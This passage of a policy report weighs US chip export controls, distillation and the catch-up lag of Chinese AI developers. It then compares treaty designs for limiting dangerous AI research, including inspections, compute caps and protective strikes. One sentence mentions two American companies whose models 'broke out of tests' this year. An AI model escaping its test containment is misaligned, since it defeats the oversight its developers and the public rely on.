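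The controls may still have an effect, since Chinese developers might have taken the lead without them. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which neither measure counts. But Amazon was further behind than Moonshot even though it can buy all the American chips it can afford, so the lag cannot depend on chips alone.

Efficiency helps explain why a shortage of chips delays developers so little. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until methods have improved tenfold. That takes 2.1 years if g, the factor by which methods improve each year, is 3. Scher measured rates of 16 to 60 for developers catching up with existing models, which would shorten the wait to between seven and ten months.

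Part of that fast catching up comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that developers use the output of American models to make up for scarce chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this. The Business Times reports that their safeguards have helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Restricting access to models may therefore be as useful as restricting access to chips, although at present the companies run the model restrictions themselves.

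If Moonshot's forecast is right, the cloud rule would lengthen the lag noticeably. Suppose each new Kimi is still about two months behind when it comes out. Moonshot's best model would be about five months behind on average if releases were six months apart, and about eight months behind if they were 12 months apart. The rule would therefore add three months, or more if a shortage of compute also made each model weaker. Another Chinese company could fill part of the gap with a release of its own.

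### Slower training and slower discovery

All these delays concern finished models. A shortage of chips first affects a developer's largest jobs, such as training a new model or serving millions of customers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which had already built the model, stopped taking new subscribers in July because it lacked the compute to serve them.

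Barnett found in 2025 that the experiments behind many new methods need far less compute, so chip controls probably slow them less. Some methods prove useful only at scale. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a small part of the network works on each piece of text, and think it pays off most in training runs above 10^23 FLOP. But 760 rented H100s, which need no licence under the cloud rule, could do a run of that size in about four days.

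Scarcity may also encourage people to look for more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the 2022 controls. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models about three to four times its size.

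Nobody has shown that the controls caused these gains. A developer with plenty of chips also benefits from efficiency, and DeepSeek built on ideas from American laboratories. Sanderson and colleagues add that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. But even a small effect would matter because DeepSeek published its methods. If scarcity raised g from 3 to 3.5 worldwide, the limit on training compute in the earlier illustration would last 3.7 years instead of 4.2. A chip control can therefore delay one country's next model and still bring forward the date when anyone can train a dangerous one cheaply.

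Automated research could make chip controls more effective at limiting discovery. Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, but AI researchers also run on them. A company that wanted to run 100,000 automated researchers would need a large data centre, and a shortage of chips would limit how many it could run. The shortage would not stop a small group that wanted to run only a few.

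### National advantage and catastrophic risk

The US government built these controls mainly to stay ahead of China. In its press release on the cloud rule, BIS (2026) says it wants to promote American technology worldwide while preventing that technology from threatening national security. The rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it doesn't specify how developers should test their models. An American company may fill a Malaysian data centre with chips and train any model it likes there.

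The chips that Chinese developers lose access to also stay in use. According to The Business Times, data centres in Asia are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a leading Nvidia chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. Some of the computing power may therefore go to American developers, including the two companies whose models broke out of tests this year. That shift would reduce global risk only if the new users were more careful than the Chinese developers they replaced.

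US policy has also followed trade interests. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes how in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began judging each application on its merits. Ten months later it tightened the rules on renting similar chips elsewhere. The danger of the research had not changed in a way that would explain both decisions.

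Controls designed for national advantage can still lower the risk of catastrophe, most plausibly by making it easier for a government to restrain its own companies. A government that wants them to pause a dangerous experiment will worry less if the nearest rival is eight months behind rather than three. The controls may also reduce leakage from a domestic ban on research. In the earlier illustration, with 30% of the world's research out of reach, the ban made the compute limit last 6.9 years. If chip controls cut that foreign research by a tenth, the limit would last 7.2 years, and if they cut it by a third, 8.1 years. A cut of a tenth seems more realistic, since early experiments need so few chips. Neither benefit follows if the leading country uses its advantage only to move faster.

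The same controls can make a race worse. A government that sees its companies cut off may conclude that its rival is seeking permanent superiority and spend more on AI. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that American allegations that Kimi K3 involved distillation and restricted Nvidia hardware have already raised tensions. Supporters of the controls reply that China was competing hard long before 2022, and that selling it more chips would not make it stop.

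Controls can also make research harder to monitor. Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave no formal records, so an authority that later wanted to count every chip might never find them. He also notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes new ones easy to track. China is trying to change that, and Radar Digital reports that Alibaba is using more chips of its own design. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its power to cut off supplies and much of its knowledge of how many chips exist. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so the controls have probably sped up this change rather than caused it.

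Safety rules are easier to enforce on rented chips than on smuggled or domestically made ones, because the data centre's operator knows who the customer is, can see how much compute they use and can cut off their access. BIS already attaches conditions to H200 exports, including independent testing of the chips in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access. It could license rented compute on condition that the developer guards its weights, seals its tests and reports any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company might accept these terms if the alternative was a year's delay, but it would have much less reason to trust them if American developers using the same data centre were exempt.

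## Reaching research abroad by agreement between states

A laboratory that sells nothing abroad and has its own chips and money can ignore most foreign law but not its own government. Under an international agreement, each member state applies a common rule to research on its territory and lets the other members check compliance, for example by sending inspectors to its laboratories.

The benefit depends on how many states join. In the earlier illustration, a ban on restricted research made the limit on training compute last 6.9 years when 30% of the world's research was out of reach. If an agreement cut that share to 5% and members complied as well as before, the limit would last about 11 years.

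### Who would run the agreement

The most detailed design is the November 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with the United States and China and aims to bring in everyone else. It has three levels:

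- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus. It approves inspections, pays for the system and can veto the technical staff's decisions.
- A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and reviews training runs. Each member sends a representative to its Research Controls division, which keeps the list of restricted research up to date.
- An agency in each member state explains the rules to researchers who work close to the restricted areas, and penalises those who break them.

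Other members would have little power. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. India or France might hesitate to sign an agreement that two other countries could rewrite. In return for joining, members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision.

The draft's ban covers funding, hosting, teaching and publishing prohibited research because a project can be spread over several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. If all three are members, each has to stop its part of the project.

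### A researcher who moves to a non-member state

Suppose France has joined the agreement, and a French expert on training methods moves to a country that has not joined and continues prohibited work there. The French agency would probably notice, because the draft suggests tracking the jobs of people who used to do restricted research. French universities and companies could no longer pay the researcher or collaborate on the project.

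However, the draft doesn't clearly require France to punish the researcher. It requires members to set penalties that deter "domestic researchers" and to prevent prohibited research within their jurisdiction, but it doesn't define jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because it requires members to apply their criminal law to what their citizens do anywhere in the world. An AI agreement should copy that clause, although France would still have to wait for the researcher to return or for another country to hand them over.

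Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China is a member.

Paying researchers to do other work may be more effective. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, an eighth of what the hypothetical frontier company in the earlier comparison spends on AI.

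The researcher would also need chips. Members could not normally sell any to the new country, but the draft lets people in non-member states rent chips in member states. Monitors would probably notice a large training run but would be less likely to notice a small experiment, because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval and clusters of up to 16 H100s can stay outside the monitored facilities. A cloud company that knowingly helped would put its government in breach, but the company might not know what its customer was doing. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban rentals to non-members, which would close part of this gap.

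### A member suspected of a secret programme

Now suppose that several members suspect Brazil, which has joined but has no seat on the Council, of hiding a laboratory. A dispute could go like this:

1. A member tells Brazil, the Council and the head of the technical body about its concern. Brazil has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States and China can order a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Brazil has to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
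3. Inspectors whom both Brazil and the accuser have approved search the site. They report only what is relevant to the agreement.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make Brazil give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

Evidence of a violation might come from satellites, spies or an insider. The draft requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and voids any contract that forbids reporting a violation. These provisions improve on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors when the Soviet Union violated it.

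A day's warning of an inspection is too short to empty a large data center of its chips, but a small group could move its only server before anyone asked for an inspection. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so checking 100 suspected small sites in one country would take at least five years.

The procedure works much less well if the suspect is China. The Council decides by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of its own laboratory and then veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no state asked for one in that treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation harms diplomatic relations.

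Scher and colleagues rely on other checks between the two powers. Each would run its own intelligence operation and receive everything the technical body learns, and each could place auditors in the other's high-risk organisations. Both powers would probably refuse to sign without a veto, but the veto makes inspections most reliable against the countries least able to build frontier AI.

### A state that refuses to join

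Members would first restrict the refusing state's supply of chips. The technical body would by default refuse to allow sales to that state of AI chips or the equipment that makes them. Members would also need the body's permission to sell it other modern chips, including many of those in phones and cars. These restrictions give governments that don't fear superintelligence a reason to join. Taiwan has chip factories, but its disputed status could keep it from signing. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

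This approach has good precedent. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared ways to govern military technologies and found only one multilateral method with a strong record, in which a few powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it and stop it from spreading. The method works without the consent of the countries that go without the technology, but it takes steady effort, because companies want to sell to those countries and great powers tend to overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, for example, Western states replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with a looser arrangement.

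Like the American export controls, denying chips to a refusing state would hinder frontier training runs much more than early experiments, for which the state may already own enough chips.

#### Protective actions

If a refusing state continued, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. To take such action, a member needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It must keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat is over. It does not need the Security Council's prior approval, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

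A treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join it. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone. But most international lawyers accept pre-emption only against an imminent attack, if at all, and a training run would be hard to fit into that rule. The target state and its allies would probably call a strike an act of war.

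Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, but some states that might refuse to join the agreement could. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with the other over research that looks harmless. But they warn that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

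The best defence of the clause is that frightened governments would use force even without it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement is meant to avert military conflict by giving governments alternatives, such as inspections and a way to settle disputes. Clear rules might also deter a state from starting a large project that it knows others will attack.

This defence is reasonable for big data centres, which both sides can see, but much weaker for research. The draft allows protective actions over prohibited research as well as training runs, and the evidence about a small laboratory would nearly always be ambiguous. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A safer text would permit force only against training runs far above the limit and leave research violations to sanctions.

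Leaving the agreement would not free a state from these threats. A member has to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. It is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply. Scher and colleagues mention that each could install a switch in the other's data centres to permanently disable the chips, but they left this out of the draft.

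### Would great powers accept such limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers limiting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. States gave up biological weapons when the leading powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences when these barely worked, and the United States left the treaty once the technology looked more promising.

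Supporters of the MIRI draft can answer that states would give up nothing they want, because a superintelligence nobody controls is useless as a weapon. This is a good answer for leaders who believe they would lose control, but a general who thinks his engineers can control the next model will still want it. The draft would also stop research on weaker models with obvious military uses.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a state is more willing to accept limits when it does not know whether it would win the AI race. The leading Chinese models are a few months behind the best public American ones, so an agreement may be easier to reach now than after one side has a clear lead.

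### Other designs

#### A compute cap alone

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty bans human-level AI and any system above 10^24 FLOP, and regulates systems above 10^21. Its main attraction is that it sets no limits on research into better algorithms. Nobody has to decide which ideas are dangerous, question scientists or censor papers, and inspectors can concentrate on large groups of chips.

The objection that methods keep improving applies here too. Miotti accepts it and proposes that members review the ban's threshold every year. But if methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), the threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within 6.3 years to have the same effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor groups with only eight chips.

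The text also needs two fixes. It counts only 32-bit operations, although developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a company could claim that almost none of the operations in its training run count. It also bans possession as well as development, which would outlaw copies of large open models that people have already downloaded. The MIRI draft avoids both problems.

#### A shared international laboratory

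States could instead do all the most advanced work together and forbid it elsewhere. In 1946 an American committee proposed this for nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Its members concluded that inspectors could not keep rival states safe, and wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a version for AI could work with less intrusive monitoring. An inspector who found a large computing cluster outside the shared laboratory would not have to work out what it was for, because nobody else would be allowed to have one. If the laboratory was far enough ahead, rivals might not try to catch up.

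The main objection is that whoever gained control of the laboratory would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to unlock each training run, or putting the laboratory where any major power could destroy it. Long-term risk is another problem. A shared laboratory removes the race, but it would go on doing dangerous research until somebody decided to stop, and one thief could take all of that research.

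#### Safety research without restrictions

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI can keep working as algorithms improve. They put more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if other kinds of agreement fail. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety findings. Similarly, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could start sharing its findings now, without a treaty.

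But some methods for aligning AI also make it more capable, whereas a lock on a warhead did not make the warhead more powerful. A rival may also ignore a safety method that slows it down. Sharing helps most with methods that are easy to adopt and that a developer would want anyway, and least when safety requires someone to give up a lead.

#### Standards enforced through market access

The United States bars airlines that don't meet its safety standards, and this has raised standards worldwide. A group of rich countries could likewise refuse to buy models from developers that test carelessly or leave their weights unguarded. They would not need China's consent or any new inspectors abroad. The EU's AI Act suggests that a condition on sales can cover how a company developed the model.

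Emery-Xu and colleagues think this approach is promising for civilian AI but would not stop a military race, and an army doesn't need customers.

#### How the designs handle the three cases

| Design | Researcher moves to a non-member | Member suspected of a secret programme | State refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Loses members' money and colleagues, but may still rent a few chips | Inspection, unless the United States or China objects | Loses access to chips and risks sanctions or attack |
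| Compute cap alone | Can continue small experiments, even at home | Inspectors look for large training runs only | Members report suspected dangerous work to the UN Security Council |
| Shared laboratory | Has no large cluster to work on, unless the new country builds one | Any large cluster is a violation | Has to compete with the shared laboratory |
| Safety research only | Breaks no rule | Breaks no rule | Can still use published findings |
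| Market standards | Not affected unless the work leads to a product for those markets | Covered only if the programme leads to sales | Its companies lose customers |

Only the MIRI draft would directly slow the small experiments that produce new methods. It is also the hardest proposal to negotiate and the only one that authorises force. A government could begin with safety research and market standards, which need the fewest signatures, and use them to build the trust needed for a cap.

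### Where diplomacy stands

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He was asking countries to negotiate, and his request contains no rules on research or anything else. His term ends on 31 December, so the work will fall to a successor.

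Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. These promises may affect some research, since outside testers could examine a model before release and an alert could concern a break-in during a test. None of the reported commitments restricts what a signatory may train or study.

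President Trump's position has shifted during the autumn. Rendall and colleagues note that in September he was still insisting that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. An agreement that restrained both countries equally could meet that condition. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which would surely include allowing foreign inspectors into American laboratories.

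China has shown more interest in international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, mainly to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing more Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety. But supporting an organisation is much easier than letting American auditors into Chinese companies. China's proposed export controls also would not restrict research within China.

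The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits their use of AI but does not affect research. MIRI suggests working toward a full agreement by starting with similar promises, such as not using AI to attack power grids or hospitals. The two governments would then set up secure channels between their AI officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs. This notice would cover AI development before release, and neither side would have to admit inspectors.
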